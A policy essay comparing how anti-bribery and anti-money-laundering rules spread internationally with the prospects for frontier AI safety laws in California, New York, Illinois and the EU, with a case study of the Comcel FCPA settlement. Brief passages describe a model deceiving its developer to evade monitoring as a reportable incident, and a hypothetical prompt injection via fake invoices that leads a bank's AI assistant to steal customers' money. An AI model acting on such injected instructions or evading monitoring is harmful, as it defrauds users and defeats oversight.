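# What the spread of anti-bribery and anti-money-laundering compliance predicts for AI safety obligations

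## The two compliance regimes and how rules spread between countries

Anti-bribery and anti-money-laundering (AML) rules both make companies help prevent cross-border crime. Anti-bribery rules forbid companies to bribe foreign officials. AML rules require banks and some other businesses to check who their customers are and report payments that look like the proceeds of crime. In the mid-1970s, no country punished its companies for bribing officials abroad, and none treated money laundering as a crime. Today 46 states are parties to a treaty against foreign bribery, and over 200 jurisdictions have committed to a common AML standard. Many are middle-income countries, such as Brazil and Nigeria, that had no part in writing the first rules, which were written by a few rich states.

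Political scientists call this kind of spread diffusion, meaning that when some states or firms adopt a rule, they influence whether others adopt it later. A few governments have begun to put safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, but nobody yet knows whether those duties will spread as the anti-bribery and anti-money-laundering rules did.

### Bribing officials abroad

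In foreign bribery, a company pays an official for something that a foreign government controls, such as a contract, a licence or permission to drill. *Influence Abroad*, by the American open-government group the Sunlight Foundation, describes a typical large case. TSKJ, a consortium of an American, a Japanese, a French and a Dutch-Italian firm, wanted to build gas plants in Nigeria and paid Nigerian officials through go-betweens, including a British lawyer. No single police force could see the whole transaction, and the officials who took the money belonged to the government with the most obvious right to prosecute. The case came to court because American, British and French authorities worked together, and the firms and individuals involved paid $1.65 billion in total.

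The first law against bribing foreign officials grew out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators looking into illegal corporate gifts to Richard Nixon's campaign found secret funds in the books of leading American companies, and some of that money had gone to politicians overseas. The aircraft maker Lockheed had bribed officeholders on a large scale, which led to the conviction of a former Japanese prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which President Carter signed in 1977. Some sceptics of creating a new crime wanted companies only to disclose what they paid abroad, because prosecutors would then not have to prove offences committed in other countries.

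The FCPA has two parts. Its ban on bribes makes it a crime to give a foreign official "anything of value" to win or keep business, with the intent that the official misuse their position. The ban also covers payments made through an agent, and it counts managers of state-owned firms, party leaders and candidates as officials. The official who accepts the bribe commits no offence under the Act. The other part, the books-and-records rules, requires every company whose securities trade on US markets to keep accurate accounts. Companies seldom record a bribe as a bribe. They enter it as something like a "consulting fee", and the false entry is itself an offence, which a prosecutor can often prove from the company's own papers. The accounting rules have produced more prosecutions than the ban, according to the Sunlight Foundation.

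American companies resented being the only ones under a law like the FCPA. Foreign rivals without a US listing or operation could go on paying bribes, and the Americans complained of competing "with one hand tied behind their backs", as Euromoney's *Anti-corruption law goes global* puts it. The Reagan administration took up their complaint. In 1988 Congress loosened the FCPA somewhat, allowing small "facilitation payments" for routine official actions, and in the same package told the executive branch to get other countries to pass similar laws. The complaint about lost business might have led to the law's repeal, but it became the reason to spread the law abroad. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, judge that this complaint played a critical role in the American push for a treaty.

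That push took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose mostly rich members were home to most of the multinationals paying the bribes. The OECD first asked its members to stop letting companies deduct bribes from their taxable income, then a widespread practice. The Anti-Bribery Convention followed in December 1997 and took effect in February 1999. Each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official, set accounting standards that prohibit off-the-books payments, and help the other parties with their cases. The definition of bribery closely follows the FCPA's. *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*, a presentation by Fromholz, the head of the OECD's anti-corruption division, calls the Convention the first and only binding agreement on the "supply side" of bribery, meaning the company that pays. That is a little strong, because the United Nations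 Convention Against Corruption of 2003, which has 192 parties, also obliges states to criminalise the bribing of foreign officials, though as one duty among many.

The 46 parties are the 38 OECD members and eight others, which the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page lists as Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. Three more countries, Indonesia, Mauritius and Ukraine, asked to join in 2025 (OECD, 2025), and Thailand followed within the year. Ukraine completed its legal procedure in December 2026, and *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister called this a milestone toward OECD membership. The remark shows a good part of the motive, because no country can join the OECD without joining the Convention.

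### Hiding where money came from

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look legitimate. A drug trafficker who bought a hotel with cash, for example, would invite questions about where the money came from. The Central Bank of Samoa's *About ML* divides the process into three stages. In "placement" the cash enters the financial system, for instance as a bank deposit. In "layering" the launderer splits the money and moves it through many accounts in different places until the trail is hard to follow. In "integration" it mixes with legitimate wealth, perhaps through the purchase of a house for later resale. Ghana's 2008 law, as described in its Financial Intelligence Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, defines the offence broadly. A person commits it by converting, hiding, acquiring or using property that came from unlawful activity, if the person knew or ought to have known this.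 Bankers therefore can no longer protect themselves by not asking where money came from.

The anti-money-laundering rules began as a response to the drug trade. The United Nations had estimated the proceeds of the world drug trade at $300 billion for 1987, and police on both sides of a border tended to lose track of money that crossed it. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, met in Paris and set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to study the problem and propose measures. Its 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission, and eight other states, seven of them European. Within a year it had agreed on 40 Recommendations. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2010* (2010), their core was that states should make it a crime to launder drug money, require financial institutions to identify customers and report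 suspicious transactions, confiscate illegal proceeds, and cooperate with one another.

Three parts of that system recur in every later version. The first is customer due diligence, also called know-your-customer or KYC, which requires a bank to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it does. This gives the bank an idea of what payments to expect. The second is the suspicious-transaction report, which the bank must file, without tipping off the customer, when a payment does not fit and the bank suspects that crime lies behind it. The third is the financial intelligence unit, a government office such as Ghana's Financial Intelligence Centre, which gathers these reports from all the banks, looks for connections that no one bank could see, and passes promising cases to investigators. Under this arrangement, private firms monitor transactions for the state at their own expense.

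FATF's remit grew along with its membership, so states that signed up early ended up committed to a good deal more than they had first agreed to. Revisions in 1996 and 2003 extended the rules to the proceeds of more crimes and tightened the duties on banks. FATF added terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, describes how the organisation began as a temporary task force on drug money and received an open-ended mandate in April 2019.

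The FATF Recommendations are not a treaty and are not legally binding. Their force comes from peer reviews of each country's performance, which FATF began in 1991, and from public lists of the countries that fall short. Yet they have over 200 adherents by FATF's count, while the binding OECD treaty has 46. The gap is partly due to design, because FATF set out to enrol every country through nine affiliated regional bodies, whereas a new country can join the OECD treaty only if the existing parties agree by consensus. Even so, rules can evidently spread between countries without being legally binding.

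### Why governments copy a rule

In *The money laundry*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman (2011) asks why AML policy spread so fast to so many states with so little in common. No state had criminalised money laundering before 1986, but over 170 had done so by 2008. Sharman observes that more countries have a standard AML policy than have armed forces.

Scholars of diffusion usually distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, a government adopts a rule after concluding from its results elsewhere that it works. In coercion, a government adopts a rule because a stronger party would penalize refusal. In imitation, a government copies a rule, regardless of what it achieves, because respectable states have it or because its officials have come to share the outlook of colleagues abroad. In competition, a government adopts a rule to avoid losing money or business to countries that already have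 it. In Sharman's account of money laundering, a different agent drives each mechanism.

| Mechanism | The government's reason | Who exercises it, in Sharman's account of AML |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The rule works elsewhere | No outside party; the government judges for itself |
| Coercion | Refusal costs too much | FATF, by publicly blacklisting countries |
| Imitation | Proper states have such a rule | International networks of officials, which drew in those of poor countries |
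| Competition | Money goes to countries that have it | International banks, which treat an AML policy as a sign of a safe country |

In this account, the three mechanisms that mattered worked in sequence. First, blacklisting damaged the reputation of the listed countries. Their officials then joined the international network of AML specialists and came to share its assumptions. Finally, banks began to judge a country's general riskiness by whether it had an AML policy, and governments adopted one to reassure them. By then FATF no longer had to threaten each country in turn, because market pressure was leading governments to adopt the policies.

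Learning explains little of how AML policy spread, if learning means finding out that a rule reduces the harm it targets. Sharman finds that the policy brings few benefits and high costs, which weigh most on poor countries, so a government that studied its neighbours' results would have found no reason to copy them. A finance minister who passes an AML law after seeing foreign banks shun the country next door has also learned something, but about banks rather than crime. The argument is only as strong as its premise that AML policy achieves very little.

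This account only partly fits bribery, where competition discouraged states from adopting rules. A state that forbids its companies to bribe abroad may lose contracts to companies from states that do not, so each state has a reason to wait for the others. This is why the United States wanted a treaty that would bind the main exporting countries at about the same time. Later entrants have joined partly to gain OECD membership, an incentive that does not fit neatly into the fourfold scheme. It is closest to coercion, because a powerful group sets the conditions, but a country can decline to apply and be no worse off than before.

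### A law on the books, a law in use, and less of the harm

"The rule spread" can mean that a country passed the law (adoption), that its authorities and firms act on it (application), or that bribery or laundering fell as a result (outcome). Adoption is weak evidence of application, which is in turn weak evidence of the outcome.

A country can adopt a law long before it regularly enforces it. The United States passed the FCPA in 1977 but brought few cases for two decades, partly because building one required help from foreign governments that had no such law. Prosecutions became common only after the turn of the century, when the OECD Convention had made that help easier to get. Enforcement was weaker still in other countries. The Sunlight Foundation cites a finding by Transparency International, the anti-corruption campaign group, that only four countries (the United States, the United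 Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland) actively enforced their laws when 41 had signed the Convention. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026) still found significant gaps in enforcement. The reports on Canada and Türkiye that FATF (2026) adopted in June assess each country's compliance with the Recommendations separately from the effectiveness of its measures.

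Outcomes are the hardest to measure, because bribers and launderers hide what they do. The best-known estimate of laundering comes from a 1998 speech to FATF by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, who said that 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP "would probably be a consensus range". FATF was still publishing it in 2019. The range is too wide to show even a large fall in laundering. For bribery, conviction counts mix application with outcome, since a country may have many convictions because its companies bribe often or because its prosecutors are active. Crippa and colleagues address this by counting only cases uncovered by somebody outside the briber's home country, over a thousand of them between 2000 and 2019. They also count a country as bound by the Convention only once it has both signed and passed through the stricter round of peer review that began in 2010,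 so that a signature alone is not treated as enforcement.

### Why a forecaster would look here

The two regimes are a natural reference class for AI safety duties, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate. In all three fields, the rules fall on private companies that do business in many countries, and a handful of governments can reach most of those companies. The harm may occur far from where the company made its decision. Firms in the first country to act warn that foreign rivals will gain. Much of the duty is procedural, such as knowing whom the company is dealing with, keeping honest records, and telling the authorities when something looks wrong. AI would also not be the first field to borrow the method. Sharman reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 took the coercive spread of anti-money-laundering rules as a model for other kinds of global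 rule-making.

A forecast based only on these two regimes will overestimate the chances that a rule spreads. People study them because they spread, and a fair sample would include rules that rich states wrote and few others adopted. The two cases also aren't independent, since the United States drove the anti-bribery regime and helped found the anti-money-laundering one. Their record is therefore a better guide to how rules can spread, and what state they are in when other countries adopt them, than to how likely any particular rule is to spread.

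## The AI safety obligations that might spread

If AI safety duties spread as anti-bribery and anti-money-laundering rules did, other governments will probably copy the laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most countries have no such company, so a government that copied one of these laws word for word might have no domestic company to regulate.

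### Developers and deployers

A developer trains a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, through a vast amount of computation on text and other data. A deployer uses or builds on a model that someone else trained. A hospital with a chatbot on its website is usually a deployer. The website sends each question to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs and gets an answer back, so the hospital never holds the weights. The exception is an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. A hospital with enough computing power could run one on its own machines.

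The American laws use the word "deploy" differently. In California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prints in full, a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties, and the hospital deploys nothing. The hospital also would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further on its own data), because the definition depends on how much computing power a company has itself used or intends to use. Fine-tuning a chatbot takes a tiny fraction of the threshold.

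### Four laws on frontier developers

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the country. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, then rewrote it before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state had defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue, as California does. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

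The three statutes define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they amount to a "de facto national compliance standard", whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the states agree on whom to regulate and on most of what companies must publish, but differ on deadlines, filings and audits. New York's rewrite is already a small example of these obligations spreading.

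The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, began a year later. The EU delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but, as the National Law Review points out, left these rules on their original timetable.

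In the table, an operation is a single arithmetic step in training, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Any provider of such a model |
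| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (as passed in 2024) |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

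All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and the EU has no revenue test, so its rules reach more models. The American laws still require frontier developers with less revenue to report critical incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but they set fines only for large developers. Even for them, the fines are modest. California's $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company liable for it, although each violation counts separately.

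### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

The American laws center on the safety framework, a document in which a large developer must explain how it decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what it does when it finds one, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company. The laws cover only "catastrophic" risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

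California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and it made the practice compulsory without limiting how dangerous a model may be. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or misleads the public about following it. As under the FCPA's books-and-records rules, the company's own documents can serve as evidence. The weakness is that a company can lower its standard if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

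Developers must also produce a transparency report for each new model, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments and the results. Large developers must send a state agency a confidential summary of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months.

Under the incident rules in all three state laws, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act, is stricter. As first published in July 2025, it gave the companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

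New York adds a form of registration. Under the text that the New York State Senate publishes, a large developer must file a statement with a new office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and the developers share the office's running costs. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, enforces AML rules against them and has long experience of customer due diligence.

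Of the four jurisdictions, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

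The EU Act states its duties more broadly. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to evaluate their models and protect them against cyberattack. A company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice or by other means the Commission finds adequate. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties also cover open-source models with systemic risk.

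### The voluntary federal approach

The US federal government took a voluntary approach in 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to design a framework under which developers may let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their hacking ability, not on risks from biological weapons or loss of control. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

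In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested going further. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and developers would at first submit those models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model, American or foreign, open-weight or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

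That later stage is a form of preclearance, so it would need legal authority that the June order does not provide. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after the proposal appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

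### Whom the duties could bind elsewhere

These laws and proposals contain five main kinds of duty. In a middle-income country with no frontier developer, these duties could fall on local deployers, data centres, and cloud resellers (local firms that sell access to foreign computing services).

| Duty | Where the law requires it | Who could carry it in a country without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
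| Publish a safety framework | The three states; in the EU, companies that follow the Code write one | Nobody |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The EU; the states require companies to describe their tests and results | A deployer, for its own service only |
| Report incidents | All four | Deployers, data centres and resellers |
| Submit to outside audit | Illinois | A deployer, for its own controls only |
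| Secure the model | The EU; the states require companies to describe their security | A data centre that holds the weights |

A safety framework describes decisions that only a developer makes, such as whether to release a model after a worrying test. A duty on deployers to publish how they use AI would be different and much smaller. Governments elsewhere can also read the developers' frameworks for free, so they have less reason to demand another copy.

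Developers can test a model before they add the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, while a deployer normally has access only to the finished product over the internet. A deployer can sensibly check whether customers can trick its own service into misbehaving, but it lacks the access and specialists to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. A local university could attempt that test on an open-weight model, but by then anyone in the world could have downloaded the model. Access also limits audits, because the documents and staff an auditor needs are at the developer's offices abroad.

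Incident reporting is the obligation best suited to spreading, because deployers are often the first to see a model do something harmful, data-centre operators can notice break-ins, and resellers know who their customers are. The American definitions would need changing, though. Few deployers will ever witness an event that kills 50 people, so a law that made them report only such events would produce almost no reports.

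The case for a country to adopt security obligations depends on where the weights are. If a developer or its cloud partner runs a closed model in a data centre in Brazil, for example, Brazil has weights on its territory to protect and an operator it can regulate. If the model runs in another country, no local firm has weights to guard, and if the weights are open, they are already public.

### A bank that builds on a foreign model

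Suppose a bank in Nigeria adds an AI assistant to its phone app to answer customers' questions and pay bills on their instructions. The bank buys access to an American frontier developer's model through a local reseller, and the model runs in a data centre abroad.

Before launch, the bank can read the developer's safety framework and its transparency report, which lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. The EU requires developers to give more information to firms that build on their models. INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* lists known risks, the technical measures needed for safe integration, and a contact at the developer among the required items. A Nigerian bank with no European business probably could not enforce that duty, but a developer that has already written the documents has little reason to withhold them.

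Suppose criminals send customers fake invoices with instructions hidden in the text. Customers upload the invoices, the assistant follows the instructions, and 2,000 people lose a total of $3 million before the bank notices. This might fit California's definition, because the assistant was unsupervised and a human who did the same thing would have committed theft. But the loss is far below $1 billion and nobody is hurt, so the developer doesn't have to report the fraud to California. It may not even learn of the fraud, because no American rule requires the bank to tell it.

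Under AML rules the bank must still report the suspicious payments to Nigeria's financial intelligence unit, but those reports concern accounts and transfers and need not mention the weakness in the assistant. Other banks using the same model may have the same weakness. The EU Act might add duties if the bank served Nigerians living in Ireland. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Act covers AI whose outputs people use within the EU. The bank would then have the duties of a deployer or builder of AI systems, while the systemic-risk rules would still apply to the model's developer.

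Nigeria's central bank could fill part of the gap, because it licenses banks and can withdraw their licences. It could require banks to use only models whose developers publish a safety framework, and perhaps an audit report once Illinois's rule takes effect. It could also require banks to test their own assistants, report failures, and get developers to promise by contract to warn them of incidents. Banks would then be doing due diligence on their suppliers, as they already do on their customers. These rules would affect the foreign developer only to the extent that it wanted Nigerian banks' business, and they would give the central bank little information about whether the model could help build a weapon.

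The bank could also avoid the foreign supplier by running an open-weight model on its own servers. No developer would then watch for misuse or sign the contract, and any duty to report a failure would have to fall on the bank.

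## Anti-bribery law carried abroad by multinationals

US authorities can change how a small firm in a middle-income country does business without having any power over it, because they punish multinationals for bribery and the multinationals then make demands of the firms they hire. Suppose a Vietnamese customs broker clears machine parts for the local subsidiary of a German manufacturer whose shares trade in New York. The broker has no American customers, staff or bank account, and no American official has ever contacted it.

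### From a New York listing to a Vietnamese broker

The U.S. Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* describes three groups covered by the FCPA's ban on bribes. "Issuers" are companies whose securities trade on a US exchange or that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Issuers can be foreign, and 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2015. "Domestic concerns" are US citizens and residents, and businesses that have their main office in the United States or exist under its laws. Since 1998 the ban has also covered anyone else who does something to further a bribe while on US territory, which can be as little as attending one meeting.

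The ban covers a foreign issuer that uses the American mail, phone, email or banking system to further a bribe, including by sending a dollar payment through a US bank. It also covers American companies and citizens, even when they act wholly abroad.

The German manufacturer is an issuer. The broker is much harder to prosecute, because the ban covers it only if it acts on US soil or as the agent of a company in one of the other groups. Prosecutors once tried to get around such limits by charging foreigners with conspiracy, but in *United States v. Hoskins* an appeals court held that they could not do this to a foreigner outside the listed categories, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition of "A Resource Guide"*.

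But the manufacturer can be liable for what the broker does on its behalf. The FCPA forbids paying "any person" while knowing that some of the money will go to an official, and being aware of a high probability that it will counts as knowing. A manager who sees a broker charge twice the usual fee and deliberately avoids asking why may be breaking the law. Bribery is a familiar risk in customs work. In 2010 a freight forwarder and six of its oil and gas customers paid more than $235 million to settle charges over bribes to customs officials in more than ten countries.

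The manufacturer cannot easily escape liability by bribing through its Vietnamese subsidiary either. A parent is liable for a subsidiary's bribes if it took part in them, or if it controls the subsidiary closely enough for the law to treat the subsidiary as its agent. The accounting rules also expose a listed parent, because its accounts include those of the companies it controls. If the subsidiary records a bribe as "port handling", the parent's books are false too. The SEC can win a civil case over false books without proving intent (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter 2020, *Policeman for the World*).

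Buying the broker would bring other risks, because a buyer generally takes over the legal liabilities of the company it buys. If that company was outside the FCPA, the purchase doesn't turn its old bribes into FCPA offences, but the buyer may be liable for any that continue. Companies therefore investigate before they buy, then train and audit the new staff.

To protect itself, the manufacturer passes duties down the chain. It sends the broker a questionnaire about its owners and any relatives in government. The contract forbids bribes and gives the manufacturer the right to inspect the broker's books and to end the contract after a breach. The broker's staff attend training, and its director signs a certificate every year. The broker may ask its haulage firm to make the same promises. To keep one client, the broker has taken on much of an American compliance programme. Whether it stops paying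 customs officers depends on how much that client's business is worth and how closely the client checks.

### The Comcel settlement

Comunicaciones Celulares (Comcel) sells phone service in Guatemala under the TIGO brand. Millicom, a Luxembourg company with its main office in Florida, owned 55 per cent of it, and a Panamanian company belonging to a Guatemalan businessman owned the rest. In November 2025 Comcel signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets the agreement's terms for a set period. The law firm Pillsbury calls this the first major FCPA resolution after the 2025 pause in enforcement.

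The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2025) describes how Comcel made monthly cash payments to numerous members of Guatemala's Congress from 2012 to 2018. In return, Congress passed a law that let the company renew its rights to radio frequencies for 20 years, up from a limit of 15. Another law let it get permission for phone towers from the national government instead of from each municipality. At first, the businessman's staff flew cash to Comcel's helipad in duffel bags. In 2013, one of the helicopters made an emergency landing at a military base, and the commander reported the bags. Later, some of the cash came from a banker who was laundering drug money.

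Comcel was a Guatemalan company, neither an issuer nor a domestic concern, so prosecutors relied on the rule covering acts in US territory. The agreement describes several payments through American bank accounts, including a transfer of about $350,000 to a Florida account in December 2017.

Millicom had reported its suspicions to the Justice Department in 2015. Although it owned most of the company's shares, it did not run the company, and the Guatemalan shareholder kept information from it and stopped it from making staff cooperate. Prosecutors closed the case in 2018 and reopened it in 2020 after finding new evidence elsewhere. Miller Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that the payments apparently went on for almost three years after Millicom's report. Millicom could replace managers and install its own controls only after it bought out its partner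 in 2021, for about $2.2 billion. A multinational can impose its rules on a firm that it runs or that needs its business, but Millicom's majority stake gave it little power over a company its partner already ran.

Comcel paid a $60 million penalty, half the minimum in the sentencing guidelines range, and forfeited $58.2 million in proceeds. Comcel and Millicom report on their own compliance for two years, with no outside monitor required, and their chief executives must certify at the end that the companies have met their obligations.

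An attachment to the agreement sets out the compliance programme. For each agent or other third party, the companies must record why they need it, check its reputation and links with officials, and make sure its pay is normal for the work and the region. They must monitor it through training, audits or yearly certificates. Where appropriate, contracts must include a promise not to bribe and rights to audit the partner's books and end the relationship after a breach. The companies must extend the programme to any business they acquire. If they sell a significant part of their operations, the buyer must accept the obligations in the agreement.

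The agreement also covers conduct that the statute does not. For two years the companies must report any conduct that would have violated the FCPA "had the conduct occurred within the jurisdiction of the United States", and Comcel breaches the agreement if it engages in such conduct. A bribe by Comcel with no American link could therefore revive the prosecution.

Little of this text was specific to Comcel. Miller Chevalier compared the attachment with the version prosecutors used in 2024 and found only two substantive differences. The attachment dropped a sentence about whistleblower protection and made a rule on pay incentives subject to local labour law. So each settlement gives another multinational much the same template to pass on to its partners.

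### What happens to other firms

Settlements like Comcel's have a wider effect only if companies that have not broken the law also change their behaviour. The growth in fines gives them good reason to. In *Who Benefits from Anti-Corruption Enforcement?*, Goldman and Zeume (2021) count $133 million in FCPA fines from 1977 to 2003 and $24.6 billion from 2004 to 2018. Foreign companies are frequent targets. Companies with foreign parents were involved in 40 of 82 criminal corporate cases sampled between April 2016 and January 2025, according to a study by Luskin and Vuona summarised in Secretariat's *FCPA Enforcement* (2026).

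Christensen and his co-authors used the sharp rise in US enforcement around 2005 to measure how companies responded. After the rise, investment from OECD countries into countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9 per cent, measured against the size of the investing economies. American companies did not pull back more than others, and the fall was similar whether or not the investor's home country enforced its own law against foreign bribery, which points to US enforcement as the cause.

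Accounting standards and other things also changed around 2005, so the study then compared companies from the same country. Non-American companies with a US listing or US operations cut capital spending in high-risk countries by about 16 per cent more than companies without such ties. When companies subject to the FCPA bought businesses in those countries, they investigated them for about 43 days, or 34 per cent, longer. Companies already operating there reported internal control weaknesses at a rate 7.5 percentage points lower than companies with no such operations.

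These results support both parts of the Vietnamese broker example, though they do not measure bribery itself. Multinationals tightened their controls, and some also invested less. A broker whose client leaves the country no longer gets anti-bribery training or signs anti-bribery clauses with that client. US law can therefore reduce the investment through which its rules spread abroad, especially in the countries with the most bribery.

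Goldman and Zeume studied how 88 enforcement actions between 2004 and 2017 affected the punished companies' competitors, using the accounts of more than 420,000 firms in 104 countries outside the OECD. After each action, they compared firms in the offender's country and industry with firms elsewhere. For example, when US authorities punished the Brazilian chemicals company Braskem in 2016, the competitors in the study were the 372 other chemical companies in Brazil.

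The unpunished competitors' revenue rose by 6.4 per cent on average, and their revenue per dollar of assets by 4.2 per cent. Nearly all the gain went to firms in larger business groups, particularly foreign-owned ones, while independent local firms gained little. According to the study, productive firms with little experience of bribery do better once a rival can no longer win contracts through bribes. Perceived corruption also fell in countries after their first FCPA case, though news coverage may have changed perceptions. The uneven gains matter for the spread of rules because foreign subsidiaries that already have compliance programmes have a reason to welcome a local law that makes everyone else adopt one, while the typical local firm does not.

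*Policing the world?*, a preliminary draft of a 2023 conference paper by Cheng and Jandhyala, tests whether purely local firms react to US enforcement. It uses World Bank surveys that ask firms in developing countries about their business conditions and can take months to complete. In 21 surveys across 20 countries, a US enforcement action happened to occur partway through, so the researchers compared firms interviewed before the action with those interviewed afterwards. Most were domestic firms outside US jurisdiction.

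Interviewers had asked firms what share of sales similar firms paid to officials in informal payments or gifts. The average answer was 1.27 per cent. After a US action it was 0.27 percentage points lower, about a fifth of the average, after adjusting for differences between firms. The draft's figure of a 27.1 per cent fall apparently confuses percentage points with a percentage. The evidence is weak by the usual standard, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time.

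Even if the drop is real, it may not mean less bribery. Interviewers also rated the firms' answers as less truthful after an enforcement action. Cheng and Jandhyala conclude that managers had become more careful about what they admitted, perhaps because they feared their own government would start investigating. US cases may make local firms less willing to talk about bribery before they make them stop.

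### From company practice to law in Brazil and Russia

Company practice becomes harder to reverse when a government writes it into law. There is some evidence that American cases push governments to do this. Cheng and Jandhyala cite a 2011 study by Kaczmarek and Newman, which found that countries that had experienced FCPA enforcement were twenty times as likely to enforce their own rules. But that finding is about enforcing existing laws. Brazil and Russia are a better test of why governments adopt new duties for companies, because both adopted such duties in 2013.

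The OECD Convention, which Brazil ratified in 2000, obliged it to hold companies liable for bribing foreign officials. But Brazil's criminal law punished individuals, and companies largely escaped punishment. The government sent Congress a bill to close the gap in 2010, but it stalled. In June 2013 mass protests broke out over bus fares, public services and corruption. Congress passed the bill within weeks, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it into law as the Clean Company Act on 1 August. The act makes companies liable for bribing Brazilian or foreign officials without proof that anyone in management was at fault. Fines can reach 20 per cent of a company's gross revenue for the previous year.

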